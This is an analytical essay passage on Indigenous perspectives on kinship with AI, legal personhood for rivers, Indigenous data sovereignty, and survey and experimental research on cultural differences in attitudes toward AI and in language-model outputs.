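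Michelle Lee Brown, who is Basque, gives the machine a more active part in the relationship. She designed a virtual-reality game in which an AI in the form of an eel teaches traditional knowledge, and only in Basque. The eel stays away if the moon or the season is wrong. If a player tries to force a lesson, it shakes its head and leaves, and if a player quits without a proper goodbye, it may not appear next time. Most commercial assistants, by contrast, answer at any hour, and Brown's design would not suit an assistant for medical emergencies.

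An AI treated as a relative could also be overbearing. In a short story in the same collection, Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne software engineer, imagines a sovereign Hawaiʻi where every visitor has to use an AI guide. The state punishes people for speaking other languages in most public places and uses social credit scores to improve their manners. This system might protect Hawaiian culture very well, but visitors would have little privacy, and Hawaiians who disagreed with the official version of the culture would presumably have trouble too.

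### Who speaks for a river?

Lawmakers in two countries have turned similar ideas into legal rights. New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled the historical claims of Whanganui Iwi, the Māori people of the river, against the Crown. The Act describes the river, called Te Awa Tupua, as "an indivisible and living whole", and the river's values include the saying "I am the River and the River is me". Gerrard Albert, a spokesman for the iwi, told the Whanganui Chronicle that his people had always seen the river as a single living being. According to Kelly (2020), the Whanganui was the first river in the world to become a legal person, although New Zealand had given the same status to Te Urewera, a mountainous region, three years earlier.

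Ecuador's 2008 constitution covers nature as a whole. Nearly 64 per cent of voters approved it in a referendum, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Its main article on nature, reprinted in English by the British foundation FDSD, uses the Andean name Pacha Mama.

| | Whanganui River | Nature in Ecuador |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the rights | One river from the mountains to the sea, with its tributaries and its "metaphysical elements" | Nature, or Pacha Mama |
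| What the text grants | The rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person, and the parts of the riverbed that the Crown owned | Respect for its existence, the upkeep and regeneration of its life cycles, and restoration |
| Who speaks | Te Pou Tupua, an office of two people: one nominee of the iwi with interests in the river and one of the Crown | Any person, community, people or nation |
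| Limits | Existing private property and rights to water and fish stay as they were | People keep a right to benefit from the environment |

If the riverside land in the invented case lay beside the Whanganui, the Act would not stop the woman from selling it. Officials deciding on a permit for the data centre would have to take account of the river's status and explain in writing how they had done so. They could treat that status as decisive but would not have to. In Ecuador, a stranger from the other end of the country could go to court on the river's behalf without a lawyer. If the public body concerned failed to answer, the judge would presume the complaint was true.

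Both arrangements have drawbacks. Two official speakers can build up knowledge of the river and have to answer to its people, but the government nominates one of them, and it may want to build something. If anyone can speak for the river, no office can stop them, but nothing guarantees that the person who goes to court knows or cares what the people living beside the river want.

Nature's interests may also conflict with those of the people who live closest to it. *What does it mean to give nature rights?* (Brookshire, 2026) describes a case about the Jambato harlequin toad, which people thought was extinct in Ecuador until a child found some near the town of Angamarca in 2016. The town was delighted at first, but then work started on a road upgrade without proper environmental safeguards, and the toad's survival came into conflict with a road that people needed. When a public policy threatens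 constitutional rights, Ecuadorian officials must change it or find another way to reconcile the rights in conflict, but the rule doesn't specify how much weight to give the toad's existence against the town's need for a road.

Governments also have to enforce legal rights for them to have any effect. In 2021, Ecuador's Constitutional Court relied on the rights of nature to stop mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest. Yet Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026) reports that oil production continued through 2025 in Block 43, an area of Yasuní National Park, despite a 2023 referendum vote to end it and an order from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The court issued that order to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane, two peoples who live there in voluntary isolation, so the case did not test the rights of nature. But it does show that an Ecuadorian government can ignore both its voters and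 an international court when oil revenue is at stake.

Neither text makes a river's rights depend on whether it is conscious. Legal personality is a tool, and Community Law's *Legal personality for maunga, awa and other natural features of the land* compares it with a company's separate legal identity. A parliament could give legal personality to an AI system without settling whether the system feels anything. But the people who speak for the river must act in its interests. If a developer spoke for its own AI system, it could present its commercial wishes as the system's, and might even try to make the system pay compensation for an injury in the developer's place.

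### Whose recordings are they?

Indigenous groups more often ask AI companies for control over data than for kinship with machines. Indigenous data sovereignty is a people's right to govern how others collect, store, interpret and use data about its members, language and knowledge. According to UNDP's *From data subjects to digital sovereigns* (2025), for many Indigenous peoples data is part of daily life, of practices that link people with other living things, and of memories of ancestral land. If a story belongs to a relationship between a family and a valley, then a company that copies it has taken something and owes something in return, much as it would if it had cut willows there.

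Indigenous peoples' demand for authority over their languages doesn't depend on the belief that rivers are relatives, however. Te Ao Māori News' *Indigenous land defenders are being killed* (2026) quotes Barume, the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples, who argues that Indigenous peoples' land rights come from long ownership and use as distinct nations, not from any state's recognition. A similar argument would justify their authority over their languages.

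Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, put data sovereignty into practice by building speech tools. It had decades of recordings of fluent elders and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018 it held a competition in which about 2,500 people read Māori sentences aloud, and in ten days it collected around 300 hours of labelled speech. It used this speech to train a recognition model, and later reported that the model transcribed Māori with about 92 per cent accuracy.

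Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Outsiders must ask permission to use the data, and their projects must benefit Māori. The broadcaster turned down an American company's offer to pay for recordings, partly because it didn't want Māori to have to buy services built on their own voices.

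Te Hiku, a small organisation, built a useful tool and kept control of its data, but its licence couldn't bind companies that took Māori speech from elsewhere. In 2023, members of its team criticised OpenAI for training Whisper, its speech recognition model, on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio gathered from the internet. Guardians also have to decide who counts as Māori and what counts as a benefit. A Māori developer who wanted the recordings for a commercial game might disagree with them about both.

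### The 2026 proposals

In an opinion piece for the United Nations (2026) magazine *UN Chronicle*, Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park of the United Nations University propose to extend this kind of control to AI policy in general. They make five proposals:

- AI policies should treat Indigenous data sovereignty as a legal and ethical requirement from the start of a project.
- Indigenous communities should lead in deciding how data about them is divided into categories, and who may refuse its use.
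- Developers should obtain free, prior and informed consent at every stage, including when they revise a system.
- Indigenous people should sit on the bodies that set standards and audit systems, with the power to decide.
- Some knowledge should stay under community rules, and some should never become digital.

These are mostly claims about authority, and a government could adopt all five without thinking of any machine as kin. They also don't specify what values a model should have. In Global Issues' *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025), the Indigenous activist Moi Guiquita likewise says that who designs AI, and with what ethics, matters more than how people use it. He says that governments and companies already use AI to monitor Indigenous communities and treat their leaders as criminals.

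Consent at every stage is the hardest of the five to carry out. A community can quickly withdraw a recording from an archive, but nobody can simply delete its influence from a trained model, because training on it slightly changed a vast number of the model's internal values. To honour a later refusal, the developer might have to train the model again without the recording, which could cost millions. That expense is a strong reason to ask for consent before training, but it also gives companies a strong motive to define consent narrowly.

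Someone also has to give consent on the people's behalf. If a tribal council approves the use of some songs but the family that sings them objects, a developer can't decide which of them to listen to just by appealing to "the community."

### Is the picture romantic?

In *The Ecological Indian* (1999), the anthropologist Shepard Krech challenged the popular image of Native Americans as people who lived in nature without damaging it. He described communal hunts that sometimes killed more buffalo than people could use, and the heavy trapping of beaver and deer for European traders. He also argued that respect for animals need not limit the number killed, because some hunters believed that animals would return as long as people treated their remains properly.

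Kite's essay cites animals that give themselves to people under long-standing agreements. Such an agreement requires gifts and gratitude, but it may not limit how much people take. A company could meet those requirements by thanking the stones and holding a feast, and still keep digging. Kinship implies restraint only if we add a premise about how much a relative can safely give, and working that out takes knowledge of buffalo herds or river levels as well as respect. Kite's cousin Corey Stover suggests something like this premise when he warns against wiping out a whole family of willows or taking what can't grow back in a reasonable time.

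Krech's critics, several of them Native scholars, replied that he played down the pressure of colonial markets and gave opponents of Indigenous land rights an argument to use. The market pressure matters for how much blame the hunters deserve, but the way others used the book doesn't show that he was wrong. Indigenous claims to land and data don't depend on his being wrong either. A people's right to refuse a mine doesn't require a spotless environmental record, just as a farmer's right to her field doesn't.

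Outsiders who borrow Indigenous ideas may also misuse them. A technology company could easily quote "all my relations" in its AI principles while buying minerals from a mine that the people living on the land had refused. The organisers of the Hawaiʻi workshops worried about misuse through misunderstanding and "cherry-picking", so the participants kept the recordings private and reviewed the text before publication. Lewis's collection says that it is no substitute for a lasting relationship with a particular community.

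But a rule against using ideas without permission would be odd. Philosophers don't need permission from Germans to use Kant's ideas, and Lewis and colleagues published their essay because they wanted others to discuss it. The complaint is much stronger when a company uses a sacred song or ceremony, or claims to have a people's approval, than when it accepts an argument and credits the source.

Kinship with machines may also seem hard to reconcile with opposition to data centres. In its statement *International Day of the World's Indigenous People*, the Canadian trade union Unifor warns that AI's demand for minerals and water threatens Indigenous lands. In January 2025, the chief of Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation in Alberta publicly objected to Wonder Valley, an enormous data centre planned on the nation's traditional territory, and complained that nobody had properly consulted the nation. Pechawis,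 who is also Cree, ends his essay by calling machines "our kin" and asking for relationships based on love instead of fear.

The two positions conflict only if being a relative gives an AI the right to occupy land without permission. Arista's test would exclude a data centre that damaged the health of the land, whatever its programs could do, and by Kite's argument, the river and the mined ground are relatives before anyone switches the machine on. Pechawis himself called his guests' doubts well grounded. Under the principle of free, prior and informed consent, the decision belongs to the nation whose land it is, so a nation may also accept a data centre for the rent and the jobs, even if the people downstream regard the river as their grandmother.

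## Do people in more interdependent cultures want a different relation with machines?

Psychologists have studied what people want from machines, whereas Arista, Pechawis and Kite wrote about how people ought to treat them. Psychologists usually base their predictions on the two models of the self. They expect someone with an independent self to want a machine to be a tool under her control. They expect someone with an interdependent self to be readier to let a machine influence her, and to care more about having some bond with it. Chinese respondents fit this prediction well, while Japanese respondents fit it only in some studies. Nobody has yet shown that the model of the self causes the difference.

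### What Chinese and American respondents wanted

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction most directly in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. The colleagues included Markus, who had described the two models with Kitayama. The researchers reasoned that because AI products are part of a person's environment, people who want their environment to act on them should also want AI that can act on them.

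They began with a pilot survey of 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people. Each participant saw seven pictures of a person and an environment joined by two arrows, and chose the one that showed the ideal relationship. The pictures ranged from the environment strongly influencing the person (1) to the person strongly influencing the environment (7). The average choice was 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese participants. The gap between European Americans and Chinese participants has a *d* of about 0.67, similar to the gap in collectivism between mainland China and the United States. But all three averages were within half a point of the middle picture. "Environment" also covered physical objects, other people, social norms and cultural ideas, so someone who wanted to heed their parents could have chosen the same picture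 as someone who wanted to live by the seasons.

The main study had new participants, of whom 127 were European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese. Each read about one imaginary future AI system, which might manage a home, look after people's health, analyse team meetings, teach, monitor endangered species or find faults on an assembly line. They rated how important it was for people to control what the AI did, and how important it was to feel connected to it. They then chose one description of an ideal AI from each of nine pairs. In each pair, one description gave the AI more of what Ge and colleagues call "capacities to influence", such as autonomy or emotions. Choosing that description scored 2, and choosing the other scored 1.

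| Average rating | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | .05 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | .17 |
| Preferred capacity to influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | .33 |

The effect size is the share of the variation in answers that goes with group membership. Knowing someone's group would therefore tell you very little about how much control they wanted (5 per cent), more about how much connection they wanted (17 per cent), and a good deal about what sort of AI they preferred (33 per cent). European and African Americans did not differ reliably in how much control they wanted, but African Americans wanted more connection and a more influential AI.

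Chinese respondents also wanted control, rating it 3.72 on average, well above the scale's midpoint of 3, so it would be too simple to say that Americans want control and Chinese people want connection. Stanford HAI's *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (2024), a summary from the institute that funded the work, makes the same point. Chinese respondents rated control and connection almost equally, whereas European Americans rated control far higher. Across all participants, the two ratings had only a weak inverse correlation (−0.24), so plenty of people wanted both. For example, a woman could want an assistant to remember her brothers' names and ask how they are, and still want to decide for herself whether to sell her land.

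The nine choices show more clearly where the groups parted. The table gives the percentage who chose the more influential option.

| The ideal AI … | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| behaves differently in different situations | 33 | 40 | 89 |
| has feelings and emotions | 24 | 44 | 82 |
| has autonomy | 28 | 48 | 76 |
| keeps up a personal connection with people | 21 | 36 | 66 |
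| takes part in social situations | 20 | 35 | 66 |
| has a tangible form, such as a body, where possible | 28 | 34 | 66 |
| acts spontaneously | 25 | 31 | 63 |
| needs care from people as well as giving it | 17 | 31 | 59 |
| interacts with people on its own terms | 20 | 20 | 52 |

Some of these answers can be interpreted in more than one way. A teacher might want an AI to behave differently in different situations so that it is gentler with a nervous pupil, without wanting it to have a will of its own. Respondents also had no middle option. Someone who wanted a little autonomy for a thermostat and none for a doctor had to choose between "little autonomy" and "autonomy". The Chinese word for autonomy may also have slightly different connotations from the English one. Still, the differences are all in the same direction, and some are very large. More than four in five Chinese respondents wanted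 an AI with feelings, compared with about one in four European Americans.

### Does the model of the self explain it?

Ge and colleagues measured the model of the self in the pilot and wishes about AI in the main study, with different participants. They therefore can't say whether the Chinese participants who wanted more connection with AI also wanted the environment to influence people more. They may have, but it is equally possible that both tendencies are common in China for unrelated reasons.

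In the pilot, which used pictures to measure the relationship people wanted with the environment, African Americans did not differ reliably from European Americans. In the main study, they did differ in how much connection they wanted with AI and in what kind of AI they preferred, so something other than what the pictures measured may have produced that difference. The gap between Chinese and European Americans was also wider for connection with AI (a *d* of about 1.16) than for the pictures (0.67), which would be surprising if the pictures captured its main cause. But one picture is a crude measure of how people see themselves, so a better questionnaire might have found larger differences in the pilot.

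The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups another variable accounts for. Ratings of control and connection accounted for a little under half of the gap between Chinese and European Americans in preferred capacity to influence. People who want a bond with AI therefore also tend to want an AI capable of one. The analysis included no measure of the self, so it can't show why they want the bond.

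The samples differed in more than culture. The Chinese participants were on average 32 years old, about nine years younger than the European Americans. Seventy per cent of them were men, compared with 46 per cent of the European Americans, and they placed themselves higher on their country's income scale. Ge and colleagues found that the cultural differences remained after they adjusted for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for everything, including the need to belong, tolerance of ambiguity and fear of losing one's job to AI. All the participants came from online survey platforms, and a third of the Chinese participants failed the attention checks, though including their answers didn't change the results.

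The measures were new, and nobody has shown that they predict what people do. Participants were imagining ideal machines of the future. People who have since spent two years talking to chatbots may have found a machine with moods tiresome, or found that they miss it when it is gone. Ge and colleagues also pooled the six imaginary systems, so a designer can't use their averages to learn how people feel about a particular use, such as whether Chinese factory workers want to feel connected to software that checks welds.

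### Do spirits make Japan fond of robots?

Writers had linked culture to attitudes toward machines long before this survey, usually with Japan as the example. In the popular account, the Japanese welcome robots because Shinto and Buddhism taught them that objects can have spirits, while Christians and their descendants fear robots. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* quotes Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created Astro Boy: "we accept robots easily along with the wide world about us".

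In *‘Rinri’* (2006), Kitano describes an old Japanese belief that the sun, mountains and trees have spirits, which people later extended to tools. Owners once marked a tool with their name and the date they first used it, when they believed it took on its own spirit. Some Japanese still take broken tools to a temple or shrine to be burned, and drive their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray for safety. In December 2005, the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for safe robots and a successful industry.

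Kitano's second idea is *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which she explains as the reasonable way to keep order and harmony in human relationships. It requires people to know their place in a relationship and act accordingly. In her account, a robot can join this order through its owner, because its spirit is tied to the person who uses it and it has an identity only during that use. The robot therefore has no independence, and Kitano distinguishes it from the robots with minds of their own in Western science fiction. Her argument supports the idea of a robot as a cherished servant much more than it supports an AI that deals with people on its own terms, which half the Chinese respondents wanted.

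Kaplan (2004), in *Who is Afraid of the Humanoid?*, offered a different explanation that doesn't depend on belief in spirits. He suggested that people in the West use machines to understand themselves, as when the pump became a model for the heart, so each new machine that does something only humans could do before is a small blow to human pride. Japanese culture, in his account, draws a less strict line between the natural and the artificial, so building a humanlike machine is a way to discover the laws of nature. According to Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?*, Kaplan worked at a Paris laboratory of Sony, the company that made the robot dog Aibo.

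Belief in spirits would not by itself make people fond of robots, because spirits can be hostile. In a medieval Japanese tale, old, discarded tools come to life and take revenge on their owners. Animism could explain affection for robots only if people also believed that the spirits in machines were friendly. Kitano supplies this premise when she says that people believe the spirits of everyday tools live in harmony with human beings.

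Rituals are also weak evidence of belief. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) describes a Buddhist priest holding a memorial service for 109 robot dogs in 2018. The service doesn't show that the Japanese think robots have souls, just as a funeral at NASA for a Mars rover, which Ge and colleagues mention, doesn't show that Americans do. In both countries, people may have been marking the end of something they had loved or worked on.

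### Testing the claim about Japan

One survey does not support the popular view that Japanese people are clearly more positive about robots than people elsewhere. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people’s culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots*, gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots, scored from 1 (least negative) to 5 (most negative). Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots (1.49), followed by the British (1.67) and the Japanese (1.75). Chinese respondents scored 2.17. The Japanese had the most negative average score for robots with emotions (2.84), although only their difference from the Germans was statistically reliable, and barely so.

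About half the participants came from online communities of Aibo fans, who were more positive than the rest, and the proportion of fans varied by country. The study therefore can't rank whole nations, but its results make it hard to claim that the Japanese are uniquely at ease with robots. The result on emotions is particularly strong evidence against a single "East Asian" attitude, since most of Ge and colleagues' Chinese respondents wanted AI to have feelings.

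In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) worried that Japanese people might describe themselves as robot-friendly because everyone says they are. So they added a test in which people have less control over their responses. Staff at Indiana University and Osaka University sorted pictures and words as fast as they could, using two keys. If someone is slower when robots share a key with pleasant words than when people do, the researchers infer that the person associates people more strongly with pleasantness. A second test used silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects.

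On the questionnaire, both groups preferred people to robots, the Japanese a little less strongly. Among men, who made up 95 per cent of the Japanese group, the difference between the two countries was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Japanese and American men scored identically on the sorting test for pleasantness. Both groups also associated weapons more with robots than with people, the Americans somewhat more strongly. MacDorman and colleagues caution that such tests may pick up associations common in a culture rather than what the person believes. The participants were also university staff, who aren't typical of either country. But the Japanese men reported far more experience with robots (an index of 11.8, against 7.0 for the Americans) and still showed no sign of a craze for robots.

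MacDorman and colleagues also report earlier interviews with Japanese researchers, who often cited Shinto animism as the reason Japan accepts robots, though none admitted to believing in it. A tradition can affect people who no longer believe its doctrines, just as someone may feel uneasy in a graveyard without believing in ghosts. But a list of Shinto doctrines isn't enough to support this explanation. It also requires evidence that the tradition influences how people respond to robots.

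Other comparisons have had different results. *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, reports an online survey in which British people felt more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people did. People's answers depend on which robot they have in mind. If a British pensioner is thinking of the Terminator and a Japanese one is thinking of a mechanical seal in a care home, their answers can't be compared directly.

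### Who promoted the robots?

Japan adopted industrial robots on a much larger scale than the United States. MacDorman and colleagues cite a figure of ten times as many per head by 2000. They think history, religion, the structure of the economy and government policy explain the adoption of robots better than people's attitudes do. Employment practices may also have helped. Japanese companies that bought robots usually retrained their workers, while American companies more often dismissed them, so Japanese workers had less reason to resent the machines.

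The Japanese government had its own reasons to promote robots. Kitano reports that the economy ministry planned to prepare robots for homes and public places in three stages, and estimated that the market could reach 6.2 trillion yen by 2025. She worked on several government robot projects and says she hardly ever had a chance to discuss the ethics of using robots there. Japan's apparent cultural acceptance of robots may partly reflect a lack of public debate. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson describes how Innovation 25, a 2007 government plan, pictured a future family with a robot in the house. In her account, politicians and companies presented robots as a way to deal with an ageing population and a shortage of workers while avoiding large-scale immigration and preserving the traditional family.

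Appeals to religion can help promote robots. Officials who want people to accept robots may benefit from saying that the Japanese have always loved them, and a story about ancient spirits makes a new product seem familiar. In that case, the belief that Japanese culture is animist would help sell robots even if animism itself did not.

Some readers treat the ethical guidelines that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence adopted in 2017 as further evidence of a distinctive outlook. Most of the articles concern the conduct of researchers, but Article 9 requires an AI to follow the same guidelines as the organization's human members if it is to become a member of society, or something like one. Professional bodies rarely address their rules to machines, and the idea that a machine could earn a place in society by behaving properly resembles Kitano's account of *rinri*. But an article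 drafted by a committee of specialists is poor evidence of what the public thinks. Similar ideas also appeared in Europe. In the month the guidelines were adopted, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that someone would have to pay for the damage they caused.

### Playing fair with a machine

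Expressing a kind attitude is easy, so it helps to see what people do when kindness costs them money. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), had 600 people in Japan play one of two games against a human or an AI agent, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment.

In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. Points were worth real money to the human players. The researchers described the AI as being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are, and it cooperated about as often as human players had.

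When a human had trusted them, 75 per cent of Americans and 66 per cent of Japanese cooperated in return. When an AI had trusted them, 34 per cent of Americans and 56 per cent of Japanese did so. As first players, though, people in the two countries trusted the AI about equally often (78 and 79 per cent). The Japanese were also no more likely to expect cooperation from the AI, so higher expectations do not explain why they returned its trust more often. They seem to have felt less free to take advantage of it.

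The players' reported feelings fit this pattern. Those who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5. Karpus and colleagues asked about guilt after the game, so they can't say whether the prospect of guilt had kept other players from exploiting their partners.

In the second game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected. Americans cooperated with humans 49 per cent of the time and with the AI 36 per cent, while the Japanese rates were almost equal, at 41 and 42 per cent. This resembles the pattern in the Trust game, but among players who expected cooperation, the difference between the countries was not statistically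 reliable.

The experiment supports the conclusion that, in the Trust game, people in Japan favoured humans over machines less than Americans did. It does not show that they treat humans and AI agents exactly alike. Their treatment of the two differed by ten percentage points in that game, and across both games the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap of the size it observed.

Why they did so is an open question. Karpus and colleagues mention research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to think that robots can feel. Players in Japan might also have worried more about their reputation, or imagined that some human would benefit from the AI's points, though no human did. An interdependent self could contribute to the last two explanations, because both involve attention to other people. But the researchers did not measure interdependence, and they used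 "culture" to mean only the country where someone lived.

In a study cited by Karpus and colleagues, Chinese people found it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle in traffic than one with a human driver. If an interdependent self made people considerate towards machines, China should resemble Japan. Perhaps interdependence makes people want a bond with their own assistant but not with a stranger's car. This would fit Markus and Kitayama's warning that interdependent people mostly attend to their own group, and the fact that the AI in Karpus and colleagues' games was an opponent rather than a helper.

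*Philosophy*, a press release from the researchers' university, LMU, generalized the Americans' answers about guilt to "the West". It also quoted Karpus's conjecture that driverless taxis might become common in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. He may be right about those cities, but Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco when the paper came out. Permits and investment probably matter more to a taxi company than whether pedestrians feel guilty about making its cars stop for them.

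### Growth, ageing, stories and trust

Economic growth and other features of a country could change what people want from machines, whatever they think about the self. A 32-year-old in Beijing has seen incomes rise many times over while phones and payment apps spread, and may expect the next technology to bring similar gains. A survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025 by researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG, found that about three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with about two in five in advanced ones. Japan is an advanced economy and China an emerging one, which may be one reason why the results from the two countries are so hard to combine.

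The results of the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries are also hard to explain by models of the self alone. About half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans. The theory predicts this difference if Koreans are more interdependent. But about half of Italians, Greeks and Brazilians were also mainly concerned, and Markus and Kitayama had classed Latin Americans and many southern Europeans as interdependent.

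Italy is also a problem for the idea that ageing makes people more welcoming of machines. It has one of the oldest populations in the world, yet Italians are among the most worried about AI. Older people with few grandchildren might be glad of a robot that can lift them out of bed, as Japan's government has hoped, but ageing may increase the need for such machines without making people like them.

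Ge and colleagues open their paper with the Japanese film *Sayonara* (2015), in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman after a nuclear disaster. The robot's affection astonished some American viewers. American films more often show machines that rebel. Films could teach people what to expect from AI, but audiences also choose which films to watch, so the films may only reflect attitudes that people already had. The contrast between countries isn't clear-cut, either. MacDorman and colleagues point out that Japanese robot comics also express doubts about men who want to dominate the thinking machines they create. Several Japanese roboticists told interviewers that comic-book heroes had drawn them to the subject as children, but some of their colleagues didn't believe it.

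Trust in government could account for some of the findings on control. In the Pew survey, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent of Americans. People who think officials will keep a system in check have less need to control it themselves. Ge and colleagues did not ask about this, and the Chinese participants' slightly lower rating for control might reflect confidence in regulators as easily as an interdependent self. Trust is a poorer explanation for the larger differences, because it gives people no reason to want an AI that has emotions or needs looking after.

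These international surveys mostly ask whether people trust AI or worry about it, not what relation they want with it. People can trust a lift without wanting any connection with it, and a lonely man may be attached to a chatbot he doesn't trust. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people how they see themselves, whether they trust their government, what they expect from the economy and what they want from a machine. They would also need countries where the explanations predict different answers. Japan would be a good choice, because it counts as interdependent in Markus and Kitayama's theory but its economy has grown slowly for decades.

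### China limits the companions

In July 2026, China brought in rules on AI services that imitate human interaction. That month the South China Morning Post reported that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing such features (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*). Under the regulator's draft, published the previous December, companies would have to warn users against excessive use and step in when someone showed signs of addiction.

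The rules don't necessarily contradict the survey, even though Chinese respondents were the keenest on connection and their government was the one to restrict it. The rules are evidence of what officials fear, and officials may have acted because many people were forming such connections. A person can also want both a bond with an AI and limits on it, just as many people want both alcohol and limits on drinking. The Chinese respondents rated control nearly as highly as connection.

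In one of the nine choices, 59 per cent of Chinese respondents preferred an AI that needs care from people. Ge and colleagues encourage designers to experiment with AI that has "needs", because this could make the relationship more mutual. A regulator might worry about the same feature in an app that earns money from the time people spend on it, where it could keep a teenager awake at two in the morning, comforting a character that says it can't bear to be left alone.

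## Which view of the person do current AI systems express?

Ge and colleagues asked people to imagine an ideal AI, but the chat assistants people already use come with assumptions. If the woman with the riverside land asks whether to sell, an assistant might say it is her share and her decision, or first ask how her siblings would feel about it.

Researchers have tried to measure those assumptions, mostly by giving models the questionnaires and puzzles that psychologists give to people. The results don't show a single view of the person. Answers to questionnaires vary with the model, the language and the wording of the request. Advice on family life may favour the individual even in languages whose speakers might expect different advice, but there is less evidence for this.

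### Questionnaires, puzzles and advice

In a questionnaire, the model rates how much it agrees with a statement, say from 1 to 7. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* gives the example "I respect decisions made by my group". Researchers count strong agreement as interdependent and disagreement as independent. Strictly speaking, this statement is about collectivism, and a picture test comes closer to measuring the interdependent self. The model sees several pairs of circles, in which one circle stands for a person and the other for, say, a relative. It picks the pair whose overlap best shows the relationship.

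Sorting tasks measure holistic thinking. In one example, the participant chooses which two of a monkey, a panda and a banana belong together. Pairing the monkey with the panda is analytic because both are animals, while pairing the monkey with the banana is holistic because it relies on a relation between the two (monkeys eat bananas). A language model might choose the second pair only because "monkey" and "banana" often occur close together in its training text.

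Open-ended requests for advice are closest to ordinary use. Suppose a user writes that she is worn out and that her mother expects a visit every Sunday. A reply could treat the problem as hers alone and tell her to protect her weekends, or treat it as the family's and ask whether her brother could take turns and what the visits mean to her mother. Many good replies would do both, so someone has to read them and judge the emphasis, which takes longer than adding up ratings and leaves more room for disagreement.

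### GPT and ERNIE in two languages

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested whether GPT-4, from OpenAI, and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, each give more interdependent and more holistic answers in Chinese than in English. The researchers ran each measure 100 times in each language and reset the model between runs so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones (Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*).

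Both models shifted in the predicted direction. In Chinese, they chose circles that overlapped more and gave more collectivist ratings. They attributed people's behavior more to the situation and less to personality. They were also more likely to reject a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, such as one concluding that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants. They gave higher odds that two fighting kindergarteners would become lovers, which psychologists treat as a holistic answer because it reflects a view of the world as changeable.

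Zhang and Lu called the effects "medium to large by behavioral science standards", but those standards don't transfer easily from people to models. The usual measure, *d*, grows as the spread of scores within each group shrinks. Among people, that spread reflects how much individuals differ, but for a model it reflects how much the answer changes when someone asks the same question again, which may be very little. A small difference in average scores can then produce a large *d*. In a later experiment by Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, two models rated how often they would ideally feel various calm, pleasant emotions. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 in English and 4.72 in Chinese. That gap has a *d* of 0.92, larger than the human gap in collectivism between mainland China and the United States.

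In the more practical advertising test, Lu and colleagues asked GPT to recommend slogans for products such as insurance and toothbrushes. In English it favoured "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance", and in Chinese "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance". The difference might reflect two views of the person, or it could be ordinary marketing sense. Someone who asks in Chinese probably wants to sell to Chinese speakers, and a consultant with no opinions about families might make the same recommendation.

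Lu and colleagues also found that telling the model, in one English sentence, that it was an average person born and living in China moved its answers close to those it gave in Chinese. Users who know this can therefore change the model's default English answers. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) quotes Zhang, who worries about countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where many people use English but may not share the individualism of the mostly American text that shapes the model's English answers.

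### Eight models and no consistent effect

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that Lu and colleagues had tested only two models, with 4 to 12 items for each task. The small number of items matters because asking a question 100 times shows how reliably a model answers it, but shows little about how the model would answer other questions. Some items also came from published scales, so they may have been in the models' training data. Lu and colleagues had not released their items or prompts, so outsiders couldn't repeat the tests exactly.

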